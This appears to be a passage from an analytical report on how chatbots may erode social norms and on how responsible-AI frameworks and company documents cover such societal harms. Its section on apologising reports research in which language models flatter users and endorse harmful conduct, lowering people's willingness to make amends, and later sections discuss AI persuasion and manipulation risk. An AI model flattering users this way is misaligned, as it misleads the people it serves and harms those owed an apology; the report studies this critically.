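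The person with threshold 0 breaks a window unprompted. The person with threshold 1 joins after seeing one rioter, the person with threshold 2 joins after seeing two, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would follow. The riot would end with one person instead of 100, even though the average threshold would have risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

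The same arithmetic applies to a norm that people are gradually dropping. Suppose each person in a village of 100 has a threshold, which is the number of neighbours who must be using a chatbot for condolences before that person does too. If one villager has a threshold of 0 and nobody has a threshold of 1, only that first villager uses a chatbot and the norm holds. If a slightly better chatbot then lowers another villager's threshold from 2 to 1, everybody ends up using it. A survey of personal beliefs might show no change, because the villager with a threshold of 90 can disapprove throughout and still use the chatbot once 90 neighbours do.

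Granovetter deliberately chose an example in which a small change alters the outcome. One more person willing to go first would have kept the riot spreading, and in real groups people watch their friends more closely than they watch the crowd. Chatbot use is also easy to hide, so people react to what they believe others do. A norm could then persist after the behaviour it describes has stopped, or collapse because of a rumour.

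Researchers can reasonably estimate the effect of persuasion on an electorate by multiplying the effect on one voter by the share of voters reached. With a norm, however, a small average effect on individuals in an experiment could lead to almost no change or to complete collapse, depending on how people's thresholds for changing are spread. Surveys should therefore ask respondents how many acquaintances would have to change before they did, and report the full distribution of answers, especially the low ones.

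### Apologising

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how common it is when people ask for personal advice, and whether it makes them less willing to apologise. They gave 11 language models a set of 11,587 requests and statements and calculated

endorsement rate = answers that affirm the user's action / (answers that affirm it + answers that do not)

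Answers that took no clear position did not count. On average, the models affirmed the user's action 49% more often than people did. The requests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members vote on whether the writer behaved badly. The researchers chose posts where members had voted against the writer, so the human rate was zero by design and any disagreement with the vote looked like flattery. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts. They also endorsed users in 47% of cases where the users described harmful conduct, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto their own work.

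Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the voters. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns.

| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
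| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a neutral tone (804 people) | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply credited to a person or to AI (801 people) | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare people who got flattering replies with people who got critical ones. In the live chat, the 10% is about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, and 50% of those who had been flattered apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies as better, and those who received them were 13% more likely to say they would come back in the two experiments with the largest and smallest effects in the table.

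This is good evidence that one conversation can change what someone intends to do immediately afterwards. The researchers did not check whether the effect lasted until the next day, or whether participants went on to apologise. The experiments also lacked a neutral group, so part of the gap may have arisen because the critical chatbot made people more contrite than they would have been on their own. Cheng and colleagues left out neutral replies because participants often took them as agreement, which is a fair reason, but they could have avoided the problem by including a group that received no advice. It would also be useful to compare the chatbot with a friend, because people who have quarrelled often go to someone who will take their side, and strangers voting on the internet probably judge them more harshly than a friend would.

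The experiments measured individual intentions and did not ask participants how many other people would apologise, or would think they should. A change in the norm would need a further step, in which people who are owed an apology and don't get one come to expect fewer. That could happen quite quickly if both sides of a quarrel consult chatbots that agree with them. Anat Perry, a psychologist interviewed in Laine Perfas (2026), in *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, says that chatbots leave out "the friction that we need from human relationships", such as a friend who says it is time to apologise. Researchers could look for this change by showing the same disputes to a new sample of people every year, asking whether the writer should apologise and how many people in ten would agree. (The models in the study are now old, and developers have since adopted rules against sycophancy, so the rate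 of flattery may be lower today.)

### Confiding in people

Friends expect to hear about each other's troubles, and many would feel hurt to learn that a close friend had told a chatbot instead. Surveys have mostly counted how many people confide in chatbots, and the count depends heavily on how the question is worded. *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper from the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, covers AI companions and what they could mean for online safety. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports new Ofcom research which found that 81% of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot in the past six months, compared with 64% of adults. Only 9% of users aged 8 to 17 had used one for company or for someone to talk to.

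Other surveys give much higher figures. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that four in five British people aged 18 to 24 had interacted with an AI companion, and that two in five had used one for emotional advice or therapeutic support. In the United States, Laine Perfas cites a study in which more than a quarter of adults used chatbots for "personal, emotional, or social purposes". The surveys differ in both the age groups they covered and the questions they asked. Some people may have tried a companion once, some may have asked for advice about a boyfriend, and some may have wanted someone to talk to, but only the last use comes close to replacing a friend. These figures also all measure behaviour. Autonomy did ask about trust, and only a quarter of young people trusted AI companions "completely" or "quite a bit", but that is a personal attitude and doesn't show whether they think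 their friends would mind them using one.

#### What the trials found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. After adjusting for how long people talked, those assigned a voice ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than those assigned text, on a scale from 1 to 4. People assigned personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those given a free choice. These effects are so small that it is hard to say whether they would matter to anyone.

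On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less. But the study had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Participants who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier and socialised less at the end, even after accounting for their loneliness and socialising at the start. However, they chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the long conversations.

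Another trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), did include people without a chatbot. For three weeks, participants either chatted with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or played word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the trial, which had 183 participants, found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. But with about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison could easily miss an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, which would be a large effect for three weeks of chatting. The trial makes dramatic short-term harm to ordinary users unlikely, but it can't rule out a modest effect.

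Researchers can also vary how hard a chatbot tries to befriend its user. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) did this by adding an adjustable signal to a language model's internal calculations, which made the model seek a relationship when turned up and avoid one when turned down. The study randomly assigned participants to different settings over 20 daily sessions. This design can separate the effect of a chatbot's manner from the effect of having a chatbot at all, which matters to developers deciding how friendly to make one.

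#### A year of companion use

The longest of these studies, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters. It surveyed 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship a year later. At the follow-up, heavier users also spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being.

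The links are statistically clear but small. A user one standard deviation above the average in intensity of use was 0.17 standard deviations below it in time spent with people, and each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 more well-being. The part of the loss that runs through human contact is therefore

0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations

Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots displace human company. But they measured later chatbot use, contact with people and well-being at the same time, so they cannot tell which came first. Someone whose closest friend has moved away might see fewer people, feel worse and turn to Character.AI, all because of the move. Nearly two-thirds of the original users also did not take the second survey, and those who stayed may have been unusual.

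AI companions clearly benefit some people. In a series of experiments, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to one relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching videos. A review of research on emotional relationships with chatbots, reported in Harrison Dupré's *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (2026), also lists short-term relief of loneliness as a possible benefit, along with rare but very serious harms such as self-harm. These findings are compatible with the Character.AI study, because a chatbot could make someone less lonely for an evening and still leave them with fewer friends after a year.

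None of this research measured a norm. The closest measure is time spent with other people, because when a user spends less time with a friend, the friend loses that time too, but a study that surveys only users misses the effect on the friend. To find out whether the norm is changing, researchers would have to ask people whether they still expect friends to come to them with problems, and whether they would think it odd to answer "have you asked ChatGPT?" A change in these expectations could affect even people who have never used a chatbot. Laws on companion chatbots would be unlikely to help them, because those laws mostly protect users.

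### Courtesy

In August 2026 several outlets reported that chatbots were making people behave like robots. *Alarming Study Suggests That Using AI Is Turning Humans More Robotic* (Tangermann, 2026) described a paper on customer service in the journal *AI & Society*. The paper introduced the term "robotoid humanness" for a process in which customers come to feel most fluent and socially acceptable when they behave in ways a machine can handle. The proposed mechanism is mirroring, the unconscious copying of whoever one is talking to. A service robot copies human manners, the customer copies the robot, and after enough repetitions the customer carries the robot's manner into other conversations.

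No experiment supports this yet. The paper proposes a framework, and Tangermann mentions, well below the alarming headline, that nobody has tested it in the real world. University of Birmingham's *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots* is more misleading, because it says the research "has found" an effect on customers' view of themselves but gives no data. The mechanism is plausible, but people already speak differently to dogs, toddlers and judges without carrying one way of speaking into another. An assessor should treat the paper as a hypothesis about individual behaviour.

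A small experiment on children partly supports both views. In 2021, Alexis Hiniker and colleagues had 22 children talk to an animated character that sometimes spoke very slowly and taught them to say "bungo" to speed it up. Most of the children later tried the word on a parent who spoke slowly, often as a joke, but few tried it on a researcher. So a habit learned from a machine can carry over to people, although the children seemed to judge whom it was acceptable to use it with. The study lasted about a day and tested a new word, which is quite different from a norm of courtesy.

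A company could test the idea properly using calls it already records. If it introduced a service chatbot in some regions before others, researchers could count how often customers in each region greeted, thanked and interrupted its human staff, before and after. However, once a chatbot handles the easy questions, the customers who still reach a person have harder problems, and many have just argued with the chatbot. They might be ruder for those reasons rather than because of mirroring. Researchers could better test for a lasting change in manners by studying calls to a different company that has no chatbot.

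### Vocabulary and ideas

Changes in language are the easiest to measure, because people leave so much of it on record. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues examined more than 15 million abstracts of biomedical papers, in a study published in 2025. For each word they extended its earlier trend to predict how often it should appear in 2024, and then calculated

excess ratio = actual frequency / predicted frequency

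"Delves", a word that ChatGPT used often, appeared more than 25 times as often as predicted. An estimate based on the words that most exceeded their predicted frequency put the share of 2024 abstracts written with help from language models at 13.5% or more.

Chatbot vocabulary has turned up in speech as well as in documents, where people can paste it. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development had ChatGPT edit texts written by people to identify words it uses more often than they do. They then searched transcripts of about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes, and found that words such as "delve" and "meticulous" became more common soon after ChatGPT's release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts drafted by a chatbot, though this is less likely in conversational podcasts. People can also pick up a fashionable word from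 colleagues without ever having used a chatbot.

A word that spreads in this way is not a norm, since hardly anyone thinks people ought to say "meticulous", but the later decline of "delve" may reflect one. Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta found that its use in academic abstracts began to fall in 2024, soon after people pointed out that ChatGPT overused it. Other words that ChatGPT favours but that attract less notice, such as "significant", continued to rise. Writers probably avoided "delve" so that readers would not suspect them of using AI. If so, a norm against sounding like a chatbot had formed within about 18 months of ChatGPT's release, although changes to the models could also explain part of the fall.

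#### Do people's ideas become more alike?

In an experiment published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked almost 300 people to write a very short story. Some of them could get ideas from GPT-4. Readers thought the stories with AI ideas were better, and the least creative writers improved most, but the stories with AI ideas were also more similar to one another than those written without them.

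A simplified calculation shows how large the collective effect could become. Suppose that writers working alone pick from 1,000 equally likely plots, so that two of them have a 0.1% chance of choosing the same one. If half of them instead take one of a chatbot's ten favourite plots, and those ten are not among the 1,000, the chance is

0.5² × 1/10 + 0.5² × 1/1,000 ≈ 2.5%

Matching plots become about 25 times as common.

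How developers train a model seems to affect how varied its users' writing is. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had people write argumentative essays with different language models. The essays became more alike when people wrote with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human ratings, but not when they wrote with GPT-3, an earlier model without that training. Training on human ratings makes a chatbot more helpful to each user, but it may also make users' work less varied.

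The loss of variety may also affect some groups more than others. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about topics such as their favourite food, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards American styles, and saved them less time than they saved American participants because Indians had more to correct. This could be a loss to any group that values its own way of writing.

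Most of these experiments lasted for one sitting, so they show what people write while they have the tool. Qinghan Liu and colleagues followed 61 students for a week of creative tasks and tested them again a month later. The students who had used ChatGPT were no more creative than the others once they no longer had it, but their ideas remained more alike. This result is surprising and the sample is small, so someone should repeat the study before anyone relies on it. The study also did not measure a norm, which would require the students to think that their ideas *ought* to resemble everyone else's. Convergence could still affect norms indirectly, if teachers and editors grow used to the common style and begin to mark down anything else.

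### Admitting to AI use

Research on disclosure comes closest to measuring a norm, because researchers ask people what others will think of them and then check whether they are right. Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll did this in 2025 in four experiments with more than 4,400 participants. People who imagined using AI at work expected their colleagues and managers to see them as lazier and less competent than if they had used another tool, and were less willing to mention it. Other participants did rate workers who had used AI as lazier and less competent, so the normative expectation, in Bicchieri's terms, was accurate.

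Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found a similar penalty across 13 experiments published the same year. In one, students' trust was about 16% lower in a professor who admitted using AI for grading than in one who did not mention it. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a belief that such use of AI isn't legitimate, which amounts to saying that it breaks a norm. The penalty was larger when someone else exposed the use of AI.

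This gives people a reason to hide their AI use. Suppose that admitting it lowers a reader's trust by 16% and being found out lowers it by twice as much. Someone who cares only about trust will then do better to hide it unless the chance of being found out is above one half. That chance may often be lower, because detectors miss some AI text and wrongly flag some honest writers' work. People could then stop following the norm of honesty about AI use while still agreeing with it.

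These experiments mostly concern imagined colleagues and last a few minutes, so they are weak evidence of how managers treat people they have known for years. Participants may also penalize AI users for seeming to put in less effort, rather than for using AI itself, in which case people who admit to having help from a human assistant could be penalized just as much. In the experiments by Reif and colleagues, the penalty shrank when AI was clearly useful for the task, which suggests that effort is at least part of the explanation.

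Telling people that advice comes from AI also does less to protect them than one might expect. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told half the participants that the advice came from a person and half that it came from AI, although AI had written all of it. Those told it came from a person trusted the source more, but flattery affected judgement just as much in both groups. A disclosure rule may therefore satisfy people's wish to know when they are dealing with AI without changing how the message influences them.

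The penalty for admitting to AI use may well fade as more managers use AI themselves. Reif and colleagues found that managers who rarely used AI preferred to hire candidates who did not use it, while managers who often used it tended to prefer candidates who did. If the penalty fades, people might become more honest about their AI use even if their principles don't change. They might also stop mentioning it because it no longer seems worth saying, much as people don't declare that they used a spellchecker. Those outcomes would look very different to someone who cares about honesty, but a survey that measured only how often people disclose AI use could not show whether they stayed silent out of shame or indifference.

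Direct questions are unreliable here anyway, since people who conceal AI use from colleagues may conceal it from researchers too. A *list experiment* partly gets around this. Researchers give one random group a list of four harmless activities and another group the same list plus "let others think I had written something that a chatbot wrote". Respondents say only how many items apply to them, never which ones, and

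share who concealed AI use = average count with the extra item − average count without it

If the averages are 2.3 and 1.9, about 40% of people have done it. Researchers can then ask respondents what share of other people they think have done it, and how many they think would object. If 40% have done it but most people guess 10%, the norm partly depends on a mistaken belief, and a single well-publicised survey could weaken the norm.

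## Checking what principles, standards and company documents cover

If a survey found that 40% of people had passed off a chatbot's writing as their own, nobody would have to do anything about it unless a document gave them that job. Whether a responsible-AI framework does so often depends on small details of wording, which are easy to miss in a text that mentions society on every page. Five coverage questions help, and a reader can put them to a single clause as well as to a whole document:

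- Whose harm does it name: that of users, other people, groups, institutions or norms?
- What triggers it? A trigger is whatever makes somebody start work, such as a planned release, a test score or a complaint.
- Does it set a duty or express an aspiration? In ISO standards "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and many other drafters follow the same convention.
- What evidence does it require, and can outsiders see it?
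- Who must act, and does that person have the power to change the chatbot or the way people use it?

### One clause, five questions

Australia's government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard in 2024. An accompanying page, *Risks and harms*, lists harm to people, harm to groups and communities, and "harm to societal structures", with democratic participation and access to education as examples.

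We can test the Australian page on the freelance platform that gave its users an AI tool for writing cover letters. After the tool was introduced, the link between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer replied weakened by about half. Would the platform's managers have foreseen this if they had followed the page?

The clause meets the criterion for whose harm is named, because it covers harm to societal structures. Its examples don't include hiring, but the list is open-ended and a labour market is surely a societal structure.

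It does much worse on the trigger. The page has yes-or-no questions about five attributes of a system, and each "yes" indicates a higher risk. The managers would answer yes to the questions about whether the tool is opaque and whether it uses personal information. To answer the question about the tool's purpose, they would have to decide whether its output has "a legal or significant effect on an individual", which one cover letter hardly does. None of the questions covers what happens when everybody uses the tool, although the text beside them mentions that AI's scalability can lead to widespread harm. The managers would therefore take better care of applicants' CVs but overlook the letters.

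The standard is also voluntary, and its wording is that organisations "should assess" these harms. Its ten guardrails include monitoring and record-keeping, which can provide evidence, but organisations monitor for the risks they have identified, and nobody would have identified this one. The standard is aimed first at deployers, the organisations that put AI systems to use, and the government concedes that deployers may lack full knowledge or control. This platform happened to have all the data it needed, but an employer who received letters written with ChatGPT would have had very little.

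A short clause could answer all five questions. For example, the platform could adopt this rule: "Once a fifth of applications use the tool, the head of product shall publish reply rates for newcomers and established freelancers every quarter, compared with the year before release. If the newcomers' rate has fallen by a tenth, she shall change the tool or publish her reasons for keeping it." The thresholds are arbitrary and somebody would have to defend them, but an outsider could tell whether the platform had followed the rule.

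(In October 2025 the Australian government issued simpler guidance with six essential practices, which updates the standard, so a company that cites the standard should state which text it means.)

### Principles and standards

The OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Principle 1.2 covers the rule of law, democratic values and social justice, and since the revision it has also covered misinformation that AI amplifies. This is broad enough to include almost any effect on a court, a school or an election. Under the more practical Principle 1.5(c), organisations should manage risks throughout a system's life. The risks listed there are bias, human rights (including safety, security and privacy), and labour and intellectual property rights. The list isn't exhaustive, but it leaves out democratic values. The principles apply to "AI actors", meaning everyone with an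 active role in a system's life, each according to their role. That makes it easy for a developer and a deployer to leave the same job to each other.

UNESCO's 2021 recommendation goes furthest in naming social effects. Paragraph 14 covers harm to any "human community", including cultural and political harm. Paragraph 95 encourages governments to study how language technology affects human expression, including whether it hastens the disappearance of endangered languages and dialects. This would be relevant if chatbots led speakers of a small language to gradually shift to English. Paragraph 50 recommends impact assessments that cover social implications.

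But the recommendation is addressed to governments, so developers don't have to do anything until a government turns these paragraphs into rules. The United States, where OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are based, was not a member of UNESCO in 2021. It rejoined in 2023, then announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary list of outcomes for organisations to aim at. Under MAP 1.1, an organisation documents a system's potential effects on individuals, communities, organisations, society and the planet. Two more unusual items are MEASURE 1.1, under which it records the risks it will not or cannot measure, and MEASURE 3.2, under which it considers how to track risks for which no good metric exists. Recording such gaps seems more useful than repeating a promise to respect democratic values. A university that followed these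 items, for example, would have to record that it had no way to tell whether its degrees still showed what graduates had learned.

NIST's 2024 generative-AI profile adds 12 risks. It recognises that some arise across the whole "ecosystem", beyond any one system or organisation, such as many organisations relying on the same model and effects on labour markets. Its homogenisation risk mostly concerns a model's outputs being too alike, and much less whether users come to write alike. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework, so it is worth checking that such a passage is still there before relying on it.

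ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, has the firmest wording. Clause 6.1.4 uses "shall" to require a process for assessing the consequences of AI systems for individuals, groups and societies. Clause 8.4 requires assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes are due. Annex control A.5.5 specifically covers societal impacts. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on carrying out the assessments and mostly uses "should".

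An auditor can certify that an organisation meets ISO/IEC 42001, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received this certification. But the auditor mainly checks that the organisation has a process and follows it. An organisation could thoroughly assess its effect on universities, find that the effect was bad, and keep its certificate. It also decides which interested parties may see the results.

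Another difficulty is that ISO/IEC 42001 and similar standards primarily address narrow AI, which performs one kind of task, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out. Risk management normally begins with a system's intended use, which largely determines the effects assessors look for. This works for a tool that ranks job applicants, but a chatbot is intended for nearly everything people do with words. An assessor therefore has to choose a few uses to examine, and can leave out the awkward ones without breaking the standard.

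| Document and clause | Whose harm | Trigger | Duty or aspiration | Evidence | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, 1.2 and 1.5(c) | People, democratic values, social justice | None in particular; they apply throughout a system's life | Aspiration ("should") | Risk management, with no social measure | All AI actors, according to role |
| UNESCO recommendation, paragraphs 14, 50 and 95 | People, communities, languages | None for developers | Aspiration ("should", "encouraged") | Impact assessments | Governments |
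| NIST framework, MAP 1.1, MEASURE 1.1 and 3.2 | Individuals, communities, society | An organisation's choice to use the framework | Voluntary outcomes | A record of risks, including those nobody can measure | The organisation |
| NIST generative-AI profile, section 2 | As above, plus whole markets | As above | Suggested actions | Mostly tests and records of one system | Developers and deployers |
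| ISO/IEC 42001, 6.1.4, 8.4 and A.5.5 | Individuals, groups, societies | Planned intervals and significant changes | Duty ("shall") for those who adopt it | A documented assessment, often private | The organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42005, clauses 5 and 6 | Individuals, groups, societies | Set by the organisation | Recommendation | Guidance on what to document | The organisation |
| Australian Government, *Risks and harms* | People, groups, societal structures | Screening questions, mostly about individuals | Aspiration ("should") | None specified for societal structures | Organisations, starting with deployers |

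All of these documents mention harm beyond the individual user, so critics who say that responsible-AI frameworks ignore society are wrong about the wording. The documents are weakest on evidence, because none of them requires an organisation to compare an institution's current condition with its earlier one. Without that comparison, the organisation's records would not show a slow decline in what a degree means.

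### What companies tell their models

Company documents are usually clearer about who must act, since the company writes them for itself or for its own model. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

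Some of the new material sounds as if it concerns society. "Care" includes attending to the circumstances of people affected and following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also added defaults on supporting people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Defaults are rules that users or developers can change, and most of the rules are defaults, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

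A model could follow all of this perfectly and still help make cover letters meaningless, because no single conversation damages a norm. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and that it rarely knows the user's full situation or what will happen to its answer afterwards. It can't know how many other applicants have asked for the same thing. Telling a model to follow norms also doesn't protect the norms themselves. A chatbot can write a condolence letter that follows every rule of courtesy, but if enough people send such letters, the norm of writing one's own may disappear.

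The Spec uses "side effects" to mean unintended consequences of the model's own actions, such as deleting files while tidying a desktop, so searching for that term also won't help an assessor find coverage of societal harms. In October, OpenAI moved the rule on side effects from the level that nobody can override to one that users can, a change that Mowshowitz regretted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026).

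One passage in the 2025 edition of the *Model Spec* commits the company rather than the model. In it, OpenAI promised not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale exclusion or manipulation, to weaken human autonomy, or to reduce participation in civic life. Mowshowitz reports that the October revision left these red lines unchanged. This duty covers an institution, but the natural reading is that it applies only when somebody uses the model for one of these purposes. On that reading, nobody would have violated it if people stopped going to council meetings because they preferred to complain to ChatGPT. The passage also doesn't require OpenAI to measure civic participation, so participation could fall a long way before anyone at the company had reason to notice.

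#### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. Its passage on preserving important societal structures covers harm to the ways people discuss issues, make decisions and govern themselves. The two main examples are illegitimate concentrations of power and the loss of people's independence of thought. Anthropic also warns that, because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

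Anthropic's document comes closer than OpenAI's Model Spec to naming societal harm explicitly. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's approach as based on rules of action and Anthropic's as based on character and virtue. This difference affects coverage less than it might seem, since both documents mostly guide a model's behavior during a conversation.

The constitution does offer one way to look beyond that conversation. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine the whole range of people who might plausibly send a given message, and choose the response that would be the best policy for all of them. If one sender in a million would use the answer to build a weapon, Claude should perhaps refuse everyone. This method works well for rare harms but much less well for accumulative harm, where each sender is harmless and the harm comes from giving all of them what they want. To recognize the harm from the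 cover letters, Claude would need figures it doesn't have on how employers are affected when everybody gets a good one.

The test for unhealthy reliance has a similar limit. Under this test, relying on Claude is acceptable, roughly, if the person would endorse it on reflection. But every speaker of a dying language might sincerely endorse using English with a chatbot, and the language could still die out.

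### How persuasion left the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's other main document, the Preparedness Framework, lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for before it releases a model. In the first version, a beta from December 2023, OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. In 2024, OpenAI gave GPT-4o an overall rating of "medium" because of its rating for persuasion.

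The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion as a tracked category. It limits tracked categories to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable", where severe means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI concluded that persuasion risks did not fit these criteria, and it believes that many of them need solutions "at a systemic or societal level".

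Is that right? The company didn't explain which criteria persuasion fails, but the evidence on persuasion allows a guess.

Persuasion looks like a plausible and measurable harm. Hackenburg and colleagues measured it directly in people, which nobody can do for biological weapons. It might also count as net new, because OpenAI includes harms that were possible in 2021 but not at the same scale or cost. Severity is harder to judge, because a changed election could cost hundreds of billions, but no one could show that a chatbot had changed it.

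The last criterion seems to be the main obstacle. It requires that the harm be felt immediately, or be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists, but shifts in opinion build up over many conversations and partly fade within a month.

The same criterion would keep out most of the societal harms in earlier sections. It is tempting to blame the high bar for severity, but a small loss can clear that bar if enough people bear it. With a billion users, a loss of $200 each comes to

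1,000,000,000 × $200 = $200 billion

Such a loss would meet OpenAI's definition of severe, but the framework excludes it because it would arrive slowly and people could in principle put it right. The framework is also built around capability thresholds, and some of these harms require very little capability, as when a fairly weak model writes a decent cover letter.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations. It also mentioned its work on content provenance, technical standards that certify where an image or video came from. Provenance does little for conversations, because a ChatGPT user already knows that the text comes from an AI. In the flattery experiments by Cheng and colleagues,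 people who were told that the text came from an AI were swayed to the same degree.

Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue, or fold it into its existing rules. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected more strongly, because OpenAI had not even made persuasion a "research category". OpenAI created the research categories for abilities that don't yet meet its criteria but deserve more study, and it moved nuclear risks there. I think this is the better objection, since it holds even for someone who accepts all five criteria.

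OpenAI still tracks cybersecurity as a risk category but no longer tracks persuasion. Each tracked category has a threshold, an internal safety group receives a report, the company's leaders make a decision and a committee of the board oversees the process. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that after further evaluations it had placed its Astra model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level, and that the model therefore needed stronger safeguards. For persuasion, OpenAI now has rules of conduct and investigators, but no test result would hold up a release.

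This may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that a new version of the framework was coming, though OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to its April 2025 announcement. Anyone who checks the new version should look for persuasion in both lists.

#### Google DeepMind's opposite decision

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a similar risk, "harmful manipulation", to the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes contexts that the company has identified, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause harm on a severe scale.

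Two companies with access to much the same research made opposite decisions, which suggests that the evidence didn't dictate either one. DeepMind's clause specifies a trigger, a test and an actor, and does so better than anything in the table of principles and standards. But it covers misuse. If an update gave Gemini a slight, unintended political slant, hundreds of millions of people might be exposed to it without the model getting any closer to the threshold. DeepMind also didn't define how large a change in belief counts as "substantial", so an outsider can't tell whether the 10-point shifts in the persuasion trials would qualify.

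### One conversation or millions

Companies have written many rules about what a model should do in a conversation, but they have made few commitments to find out the combined effects of all those conversations.

| Document | Rules for one conversation | Commitments about many conversations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Be objective unless the user asks for a particular side; support people's own choices; follow relevant norms | No use of its models for manipulation at scale or to erode civic participation, with no measure of either |
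| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | None | Tests of each new frontier model for three kinds of dangerous ability, which no longer include persuasion |
| Anthropic's constitution | Don't help anyone seize power illegitimately; encourage independent thinking | None to measure effects, though Claude should consider everyone who might send the same message |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | None | Tests for the ability to manipulate people on a severe scale |

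Even the right-hand column mostly covers what a model *could* do, which a company can test before anyone uses it. The main exception is OpenAI's search for influence operations, which looks across many accounts. But its investigators are looking for culprits, and banning accounts can't address a harm that a hundred million honest users cause together. Companies also publish studies of how people use their chatbots, but they do so voluntarily and choose the subjects.

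Rules for single conversations still matter, because a default that applies to a billion people is probably the most powerful tool a developer has for affecting a social norm. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people flattered by the chatbot were much less likely to apologise. An effective rule against sycophancy might do more for the habit of apologising than any amount of monitoring.

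The trouble is that nobody would know. Alongside its March 2026 explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI released a set of test scenarios to check whether its models follow it. They can show that a model flatters people less than its predecessor did. To learn whether people apologise more, somebody would have to ask people. (OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec in any case, so the wording of a rule is weak evidence of how a model behaves.)

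### Should the scope be narrow?

The people who wrote these documents left things out on purpose, and they have serious reasons.

One argument for narrow coverage is that a company should answer for what it can measure and control. OpenAI sets a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. The comparison above partly supports this approach, since the two safety frameworks, the narrowest texts, can delay the release of a valuable product, while the broadest texts, from the OECD and UNESCO, have the weakest triggers for action. If OpenAI added the health of the legal profession to its list of tracked risks, it would have to invent a threshold that nobody could defend or weaken the thresholds it has.

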